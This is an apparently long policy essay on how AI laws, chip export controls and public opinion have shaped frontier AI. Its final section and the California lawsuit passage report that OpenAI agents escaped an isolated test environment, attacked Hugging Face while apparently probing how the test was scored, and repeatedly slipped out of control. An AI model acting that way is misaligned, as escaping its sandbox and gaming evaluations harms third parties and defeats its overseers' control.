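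The most important difference is the purpose of the rules. French labour law is meant to protect employees, and GDPR to protect personal data. Any slowing of innovation was accidental, and governments had good reason to limit it. A cap on computing power or a ban on certain training runs would be meant to limit a capability, so its effect could be many times larger. The cost of American reactors and the end of CFCs suggest that rules aimed at a technology itself can make it much more expensive or end its use. The EU's AI Act lies somewhere in between, since it places duties on the makers of the most capable models but doesn't limit the models' capabilities.

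Ordinary rules are more likely to change the direction of frontier AI than its timing, if they change profits enough. The shift in European AI patents was small because the law made one input to AI somewhat harder to use but barely changed the rewards for the most capable systems. Car makers responded much more strongly because fuel prices affected what every customer paid to drive. An equivalent rule for AI would change what customers buy, for example by making a company liable for whatever its unsupervised agents do. A developer whose agents ask for approval would then have cheaper insurance and more customers, and its rivals would have a commercial reason to copy it.

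## What AI laws and chip export controls have changed so far

The AI laws now in force mostly require companies to document their models, publish some of the details and report accidents. They require less than SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models liable for harm those models caused, which the governor vetoed in 2024. American controls on chip exports are much tougher than the AI laws in force, because they are meant to hold back another country's developers.

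### What Europe's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since August 2025, every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control among these risks. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed bill.

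The Act also regulates uses of AI. It bans a few, such as social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work. It calls others "high-risk", including software that ranks job applicants or assesses who should get a loan. Companies that sell high-risk systems will have to manage the risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the results.

None of these rules limits how capable a model can be. The duties on advanced models also cover development, since developers have to consider risks that arise during training. But the duties apply only if the company puts the model on the European market, so they largely don't cover a model it uses only for its own research.

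For the first year of the EU's rules for AI models, the European Commission couldn't punish developers who ignored them. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it used one set to ask about security, outside testing and monitoring, and sent another to more than 30 companies that still hadn't published a summary of their training data a year after the duty began.

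The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it wants to know how many there were, whether they affected Europe and what the companies changed afterwards. Uuk also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The letter points out that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, which the EU has little capacity to check. The Commission's questions may change how companies test their models, but there is no good evidence yet that the Act has altered or delayed a frontier model.

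### The Digital Omnibus

The EU amended its AI Act before most of the high-risk rules began to apply. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties for systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys from August 2027 to August 2028.

The official reason, given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that late technical standards and slow national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies would have had to meet requirements that nobody had yet spelled out in detail.

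The Omnibus didn't postpone the rules for general-purpose models, and it strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces them. According to Mondaq, the office can now carry out inspections and, for continuing violations, impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. Ng thinks governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying models, but the EU will do nearly the opposite for the next year.

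The Omnibus also added two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that produce sexual images of children. A general image generator can also break the law if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make such images and its developer hasn't taken reasonable precautions. The regulation explicitly allows developers to keep building the technical ability to generate and alter images. The bans should therefore lead developers to add filters and refusals, but hardly affect how capable image generators become.

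One provision of the EU AI Act may encourage companies to release high-risk systems sooner. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when its deadline arrives falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A company that has nearly finished a recruitment tool therefore has a reason to launch it in November 2027 instead of January 2028. The exemption may not last, since AI products change often and a significant design change would bring the tool under the Act.

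Critics disagree about whether the Omnibus went too far. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic, writing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". That seems right about the main duties, which are largely unchanged but will apply in 2027 and 2028 instead of 2026. Civil-society groups worry that Europe is giving way to industry. According to its text, the regulation doesn't reduce the level of protection, but a job applicant rejected by hiring software in 2027 will have fewer safeguards than under the original timetable.

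### Products that reach Europe late

The best evidence on launch delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the AI governance research centre GovAI. It compares when Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released 375 language models in the United States, the EU and the UK between June 2018 and May 2026. In the EU, 11% of the models arrived late or not at all, compared with 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Most of the others came from ordinary problems, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

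Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or video had more trouble than text-only models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model, though the study ended before the Commission could enforce the Act.

The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. In the EU this happened once, in 2024, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though European programmers could build on the model from the first day. Meta, which delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, accounted for a large share of the problem. Delays also became less common as companies gained experience and regulators clarified the rules. There were none in the first five months of 2026, excluding models that developers limited to selected organisations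 worldwide.

The British figures suggest that the wording of the law matters less than how regulators apply it. The UK kept broadly the same data protection law when it left the EU. Yet Meta withheld a version of its Llama model that could handle images from the EU and released it in Britain, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, blames the EU's complicated enforcement system, in which national authorities reach contradictory conclusions, whereas the British regulator quickly told Meta it could train on users' posts. If she is right, the EU could shorten many delays by answering companies' questions sooner, without weakening anyone's privacy.

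Some delays may serve the law's purpose. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* quotes BEUC, a European consumer organisation, as saying that people aren't missing out when a company can't guarantee that its product is lawful. This argument is fair if the product would have broken the law, but less so if the company was only waiting to find out whether it would.

Apple's redesigned assistant, Siri AI, shows how hard it can be to assign blame for a delayed launch. In June 2026 Apple announced that it wouldn't offer Siri AI on iPhones or iPads in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. Apple complained that it would have to let any company's assistant reach users' private data without proper protection, according to The Straits Times' *Apple delays Siri AI for iPhone users in the EU*. The European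 Commission replied that nothing in the law stopped Apple from launching, and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, according to Chan's *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026) adds that a Commission official feared Siri AI would become entrenched before competitors had a chance.

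Apple may have had another reason to wait. In November, when Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones, mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) suggested that Apple probably hadn't finished it, and that the company could have launched it without the disputed features. Apple planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on Mac computers, and was also holding it back in China while dealing with local rules. Whoever is to blame, the delay concerns deployment, since Apple had already built the assistant and European law didn't stop the company from improving it.

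### Was Europe behind already?

Europe's weak position in AI predates the AI Act. *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a review of the EU's economy by former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, appeared about a month after the Act became law. Draghi reported that since 2017, American companies had developed around 70% of the world's foundation models, the large models on which others build products. European investors raised only 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% in the United States and 40% in China. European industry also paid two to three times as much for electricity as American industry, which is a serious disadvantage for running data centres.

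Draghi also emphasised that the European market is divided. A start-up in Texas can sell to the whole United States under broadly similar rules, while one in Portugal faces 27 sets of national laws on matters such as tax, employment and bankruptcy. Regulation is part of this problem, but much of it comes from differences between countries' rules, so a single European law can help by replacing 27 national ones.

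Since then the difference in capital has become enormous. California companies attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to just OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Even if complying with the AI Act cost nothing, a European developer would find it very hard to raise that much.

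Regulation is unlikely to have created Europe's gap, though it may have widened it, as the research on the GDPR suggests. Companies might have avoided Europe in anticipation of the Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, but Britain, which doesn't have the Act, has no independent frontier developer either. Its best-known AI company, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014.

Some defenders of the Act expect it to help European companies. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that clear rules create legal certainty and trust. They point to "sandboxes", in which companies can test products under a regulator's supervision without risking fines as long as they follow an agreed plan. They also note that flying became much safer under strict regulation while the industry grew. These arguments rely on analogy rather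 than measurements of the Act's effects, and few European AI companies have spent long enough in a sandbox to test them.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from 1 April 2023 until late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied the effect on programmers using GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, they reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

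That figure covers only "releases" (finished versions of software) by users who listed an employer or other organisation. On a normal day about 2.4% of these users released something, and the ban roughly halved that share. Broader measures of their output didn't change significantly, and neither did the output of other users.

In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced the first study with a larger one, comparing more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it began. This time they found no significant effect on overall output. Programmers with newer accounts, whom they treated as less experienced, did slightly more work without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of it. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT in 2023 gave beginners wrong answers that took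 time to find and fix. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before but resolved fewer reported problems.

*Beyond Code* (2025) found instead that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week. The two results come from different measures and samples, and a few days just before Easter are weak evidence. But people still quote the original 50% figure, which its own authors no longer defend.

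Many Italians got around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where a user is, rose by about 9%. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology. Anyone willing to spend a few minutes on a workaround could therefore regain access before the four-week block ended.

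The block changed the product within a month. To return to Italy, OpenAI explained more clearly how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and began asking Italian users to confirm their age. One national regulator obtained a few safeguards, some of which also covered people in other countries, while OpenAI continued developing its next models.

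### American state laws

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI, so the states have written their own. According to eTrade for all, more than 28 of them had passed some kind of AI law by the end of 2025. Four bills were aimed directly at frontier developers.

| Bill | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Safety plan before training, ability to shut the model down, liability for serious harm |
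| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

SB 1047 was the only one of the four that would have placed heavy duties on development itself. It would also have forbidden developers to release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. *Innovation Can’t Win* objects that the bill's off-switch requirement made little sense for models whose weights anyone can download. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. He then set up a working group whose advice led to SB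 53, which Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls the country's first law on frontier developers.

New York's bill became milder too. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited the release of high-risk models, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). Before it became law, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is a very small sum for a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

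There is little evidence that any of these laws has changed a model, a safeguard or a release date. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023 and Google in 2024, so SB 53 mostly made an existing practice mandatory. That may matter later if a developer under pressure wants to abandon the practice. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied this, and the model stayed on sale. Illinois will go further by requiring outside audits of what companies say about themselves. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require such audits every year.

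California's older laws may prove stronger. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, claims that long predate AI laws. The complaint also states that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

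The state wants penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe at most $200,000. But Bonta is also asking the court to take any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order OpenAI to change its practices, according to AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could affect how OpenAI trains and tests unreleased models, which SB 53 barely regulates. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and that it had already strengthened its safeguards. Those changes came before the suit, so the suit didn't cause them, though fear of one might have.

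Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing those laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. But a president can't cancel a state law by order, and Congress hasn't passed a law that overrides them. New York continued preparing for its own law to take effect, and opened registration for frontier developers in the autumn of 2026.

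### How chip controls work

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, including chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Nearly all the best chips are made this way. Related rules restrict sales of the machines China would need to make such chips itself. Japan and the Netherlands, which also produce these machines, have added their own limits.

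The controls have changed repeatedly, often because NVIDIA found ways to comply and keep selling. At first a chip needed a licence only if it was both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips. NVIDIA therefore designed the H800, which matched its best chip in most AI calculations but exchanged data less than half as fast. The Commerce Department restricted the H800 too a year later, and NVIDIA designed the much weaker H20. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, then allowed it again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 it agreed to let NVIDIA sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a 25% share.

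Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, and some buy smuggled ones. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024.

### How long have the controls delayed China?

Chinese developers are now about six or seven months behind American ones, but this gap doesn't measure how much the controls delayed them, because Chinese companies were already behind before October 2022 and also had less money.

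A rough calculation of the delay is possible if computing power is what holds them back. Suppose leading developers multiply the compute in their largest training runs by *g* each year, and the controls leave a Chinese developer with 1/*k* of the compute it would otherwise have had. It then reaches each level of compute later by

$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

The research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year until 2024. If compute grows fourfold a year (*g* = 4), a developer that loses half its compute is six months late, and one that loses three-quarters is a year late.

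Parrack thinks the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. If China would have had a third as much as the United States without the controls, *k* is 3 and the delay is between nine and ten months, which is longer than the whole gap ChinaTalk observed. Either the controls reduced China's compute by a factor of less than 3, or Chinese developers have made up some of the loss by copying American models and using their chips more efficiently, both of which they have certainly done to some extent.

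Chip export controls have probably not delayed the global frontier of AI, because American companies were already reaching each capability first. The controls may have sped it up slightly, since chips that NVIDIA couldn't sell in China were available to American buyers. They have also lengthened the American lead, which would let the United States slow down for longer before China catches up. This gives people who want an American pause a reason to support the controls, although the controls' main advocates want the United States to win a race with China.

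### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's base model cost only about $5.6 million, using 2,048 H800 chips. NVIDIA lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and many people concluded that the export controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

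Hicks's argument that people economise on whatever becomes expensive is sound, and it applies to chips as well as to fuel. Some of DeepSeek's work fits it closely. Because the H800 was slow at exchanging data, DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication between chips, which developers with unrestricted chips did not have the same reason to do.

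But other parts of the explanation don't depend on scarcity. DeepSeek's model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, a technique that Google researchers had developed years earlier. Every developer benefits from doing more with each chip. The $5.6 million also excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the chips themselves. And DeepSeek trained on chips that NVIDIA had designed to comply with the first version of the controls, so the episode shows the effects of a gap in the rules at least as much as the effects of the restrictions.

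DeepSeek's statements suggest that the controls hurt the company. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged that its latest model lagged leading American ones in world knowledge because it had used less computing power in training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had also postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which Chinese officials had encouraged it to use. This is one of the few cases in which a shortage of good chips seems to have delayed a particular release, though the officials' preference for Chinese chips contributed.

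More efficient methods don't remove the handicap either, because DeepSeek published its methods and American developers could apply them to far more chips. In the formula above, a method that doubles what each chip can do offsets a halving of compute only if competitors don't use it too. Over a longer period the controls may matter less, because they give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a large market that NVIDIA would otherwise have dominated. The Montreal Protocol similarly created a market for substitutes for CFCs, but the United States doesn't want Chinese substitutes for NVIDIA's chips to succeed.

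In 2026 American export controls covered AI models as well as chips. GovAI reports that the controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, which had been widely available, and the version of its Mythos model that it offered to selected organisations. GovAI concludes that American worries about national security may now keep more frontier AI from Europeans than European regulation does. These withdrawals are a much clearer case of a government changing a model's availability than anything the AI Act or SB 53 has produced.

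### China's own rules

Heavy regulation has not ruined China's AI industry. Since August 2023, companies there have had to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launch. They must label AI-generated output, disclose training data and algorithms to the government, and ensure their chatbots follow official speech policy. Under the technical standard, a chatbot should refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions in a test.

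The rules delayed some launches. Baidu, a large search company, presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until the end of August, when regulators approved it. Baidu may have spent some of those five and a half months on ordinary improvements. The backlog didn't last, and by the end of 2024 regulators had registered 302 generative AI services.

They had a clearer effect on the direction of development. DeepSeek's chatbot avoids discussing the killing of protesters near Tiananmen Square in 1989, which is clearly not a technical limitation. But this effect is easy to reverse when developers publish their models' weights. Within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity had retrained a copy to answer such questions.

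China's industry grew quickly under these rules for at least two reasons. Regulators removed the most demanding parts of the first draft, including a duty to guarantee that training data was accurate, and exempted research and products that the public couldn't use. Developers could therefore train whatever models they liked and deal with the censors afterwards. The rules also discouraged foreign competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in China, so Chinese companies had a market of more than a billion people largely to themselves. China's experience shows that AI can develop quickly under strict deployment rules, though not how quickly it would have developed without them.

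### When companies shape the law

Companies have also influenced the laws meant to regulate them. *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* reports that the EU weakened and delayed parts of the AI Act after businesses and policymakers complained that it made European companies less competitive. Late standards, the official explanation, also contributed to the delay, and nobody can say how long it would have been without the lobbying. But the Omnibus left the rules for general-purpose models in place, gave regulators more power over the largest developers and banned two products.

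The American government has also put pressure on Brussels. When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A regulator deciding whether to fine OpenAI now has to consider tariffs as well as the evidence.

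In California, technology companies spent millions of dollars on lobbying in 2025 and warned that they might leave. The Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws* (2025) reports that Newsom vetoed a bill to keep children away from chatbots that might foreseeably encourage self-harm, and that other politicians weakened their proposals. Yet he signed SB 53 that year, and in 2026 AI investors still put far more money into California than into any other state. This is a reason to be sceptical the next time a company threatens to move, though it doesn't prove that a harsher law would have been harmless.

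Companies have also targeted individual legislators. Lau and colleagues describe Leading the Future, a political fund that had raised over $100 million from backers including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. The fund announced a multimillion-dollar campaign against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, while the bill was awaiting the governor's signature.

Developers don't all want the same laws, however. Anthropic supported SB 53, and in 2026 it wrote a federal bill and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and some state laws would be overridden. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's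 *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Anthropic's draft weakens the case for relying on careful developers to ask for strong rules. A month after its chief executive called for slower progress, the company proposed a standard of proof that the government could rarely meet in time, because evidence of an imminent catastrophe tends to arrive late. Anthropic can argue that a modest law is better than an ambitious bill that never passes, and that a government able to block models easily might do so for political reasons. Both arguments are reasonable, but accepting them would benefit a frontier developer. After the criticism, Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

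## What public fear of AI has changed so far

American voters began paying attention to AI in 2026, which makes lobbying harder. It is less clear whether their worry has changed AI itself. Worry has no effect until someone votes, sues, objects to a building, quits a job or withholds money because of it. Even then, the most advanced AI changes only if a developer makes a different decision.

### How worried people are

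Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of American adults are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June were more excited than concerned. Among people over 30, most of the increase in concern came before the end of 2023. Adults under 30 have kept getting more worried, and 55% of them are now more concerned than excited.

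Americans are more worried about AI than people in most of the 25 countries Pew surveyed in spring 2025. About half of people in the United States, Italy and Australia were mainly concerned, compared with a median of 34% across all 25 countries and only 16% in South Korea. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in late 2024 that 72% of people would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% two years earlier.

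Public opinion is clearer on the pace of AI development. In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But few want it stopped. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey in which people mostly wanted companies to slow down and also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China, two goals that are compatible only if China slows down too.

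Small differences in poll wording matter a good deal. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year. In October, another pollster asked whether AI was good or bad for people personally, and 50% said good. The difference probably reflects the wording, since it seems unlikely that Americans warmed to AI over a summer of hacking incidents.

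The October poll also found that 57% thought AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. So some people think AI is good for them but bad for society, and they have little reason to give it up. Adults under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society (65%), but they also use chatbots the most. Worry has not visibly reduced use, and more than a billion people now use AI.

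### The letter that asked for six months

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It asked every developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if companies wouldn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

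No major developer announced that it would comply with the letter. In May Google said it was training Gemini. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2 and Musk launched xAI. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an early version of the letter, not agreeing to its request.

The letter's call for a six-month pause probably caused almost no delay. Nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during those six months, but the better explanation is that Google and Anthropic needed most of a year or longer to build one.

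Its effect on politics is easier to find but no easier to measure. In April, members of the European Parliament who were negotiating the AI Act answered with a letter of their own. They thought parts of the original were alarmist but shared some of its concerns. They called for a world summit and promised rules for powerful general-purpose models. The Act now contains such rules, although earlier drafts had already begun to cover these models. Britain held a summit on AI safety that November and founded an institute to test frontier models. President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report on their largest training runs, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

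The signatories don't deserve all the credit for this, because ChatGPT would have alarmed politicians even without the letter. But the letter made it respectable for officials to discuss a danger that many had regarded as science fiction.

### Data centres on the ballot

Surveys show that Americans over 30 were nearly as worried about AI in 2023 as they are now, but by 2026 they could vote against data centres near their homes. In the midterm elections of 3 November, 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on ballots in 10 states, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Voters sided with the industry on only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Some measures banned data centres, while others required a public vote before construction or only advised officials to act.

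These votes are good evidence because each concerned a single question. Elections of candidates are harder to interpret. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) cites an exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But voters could call any number of issues major, and the economy and corruption worried them more. Democrats who had campaigned for a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, but Democrats did well nearly everywhere that year, so the moratorium may not explain those wins.

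Opposition to data centres is also not quite the same as fear of AI. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) describes a survey that asked 1,000 Americans to explain their view of data centres in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of answers, noise and other effects on daily life in 15%, and utility bills in 10%. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers. The two attitudes do go together, however. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one, perhaps because people will tolerate some nuisance for a technology they like.

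Politicians changed course before the elections. In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that an automatic system was still issuing some, and the state shut the system down. Abbott still lost to an opponent who said the pause existed in name only.

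### How much computing power opposition has cost

Local opposition is the most likely way for public fear to affect frontier AI development, because developers need sites for their chips. Several organisations count the projects that it stops, and their totals differ widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) includes projects that were only delayed, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the following quarter. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports figures from the firm Relae, which also counts only cancellations.

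| Tracker | Months of 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | July to September | Cancelled | Not given | $130 billion |
| Relae, in McLaren | July to September | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

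Heatmap's total for the first nine months is at least $260 billion. Comparing this with the $800 billion or more that the largest technology companies expect to spend in 2026, as Heatmap does, exaggerates the effect of opposition, because the $800 billion is one year's spending and a cancelled project might have taken many years to build. Some of the cancelled projects would never have been built anyway. Goldman (2026) explains in *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built* that developers often apply in several places at once and then choose the best site. He quotes a property economist who expects companies to build only 180 of the 565 gigawatts they are planning.

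A gigawatt, the usual unit for a data centre's size, is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The economist's 180 gigawatts would cost about $10 trillion, or $56 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $260 billion of cancelled projects comes to a little under 5 gigawatts. But announced costs often leave out the chips, and without them a data centre costs closer to $11 billion per gigawatt, which would put the cancelled capacity at about 24 gigawatts. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, plus whatever capacity was lost in the roughly 40% of projects that don't disclose a cost.

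Meanwhile, data center construction boomed. GlobeSt (2026) reported that the property company JLL had counted just over 35 gigawatts under construction in North America early in the year. By the middle of the year the count was 66 gigawatts, according to JLL's *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (2026). The increase alone exceeds even the high estimate of what opponents stopped. CBRE (2026), a rival company, uses a much narrower definition and counts only eight markets, but it also found record construction, up 24.8% in six months. Atlanta led the country, although Georgia was about to elect a governor who wanted a moratorium.

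Opponents have still made data centers harder to build. CBRE recorded a small fall in construction in 2025, the first since 2020. Business Report's *Is America's data center boom slowing down?* links the fall to permits, zoning and a shortage of power. CBRE now ranks community relations alongside electricity supply among the main obstacles, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia has no peers for data center construction* (2026). Goldman's list of causes also includes shortages of transformers, electricians and chips, and nobody has worked out how much of the delay comes from angry residents.

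The formula used for chip controls gives a sense of scale. If opposition cost a frontier developer a tenth of its compute, and the compute in the largest training runs would otherwise grow fourfold a year, the delay would be

$$\frac{\ln(1/0.9)}{\ln 4} \approx 0.076 \text{ years}$$

or about four weeks. If compute grew only twofold a year, it would be eight. Even this may be too high for now. One Taiwanese company makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and while chips are scarcer than buildings, a developer that loses one site can put the same chips in another.

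That could change. Companies have already claimed 95% of the space under construction, so there are few spare buildings. A data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, so most projects cancelled in autumn 2026 wouldn't have opened until 2028, and any shortage from the cancellations will appear then. It will be worse if the new governors keep their promises, since Texas accounts for roughly a quarter of the capacity due by 2030.

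### After the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents gave people a different reason to worry. In July 2026, the company was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, whose chief executive called the experience "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's summary of California's complaint. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

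OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and, besides its two pauses, adopted new internal rules. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The company must also write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough for the next step. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

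In this case a developer did decide differently, but public fear was probably not the main cause. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, before California demanded information in October and sued in November. OpenAI's staff had seen what the agents did, and its lawyers could presumably foresee the legal consequences. Public anger may matter more later, by making it embarrassing to drop the rules when they become expensive.

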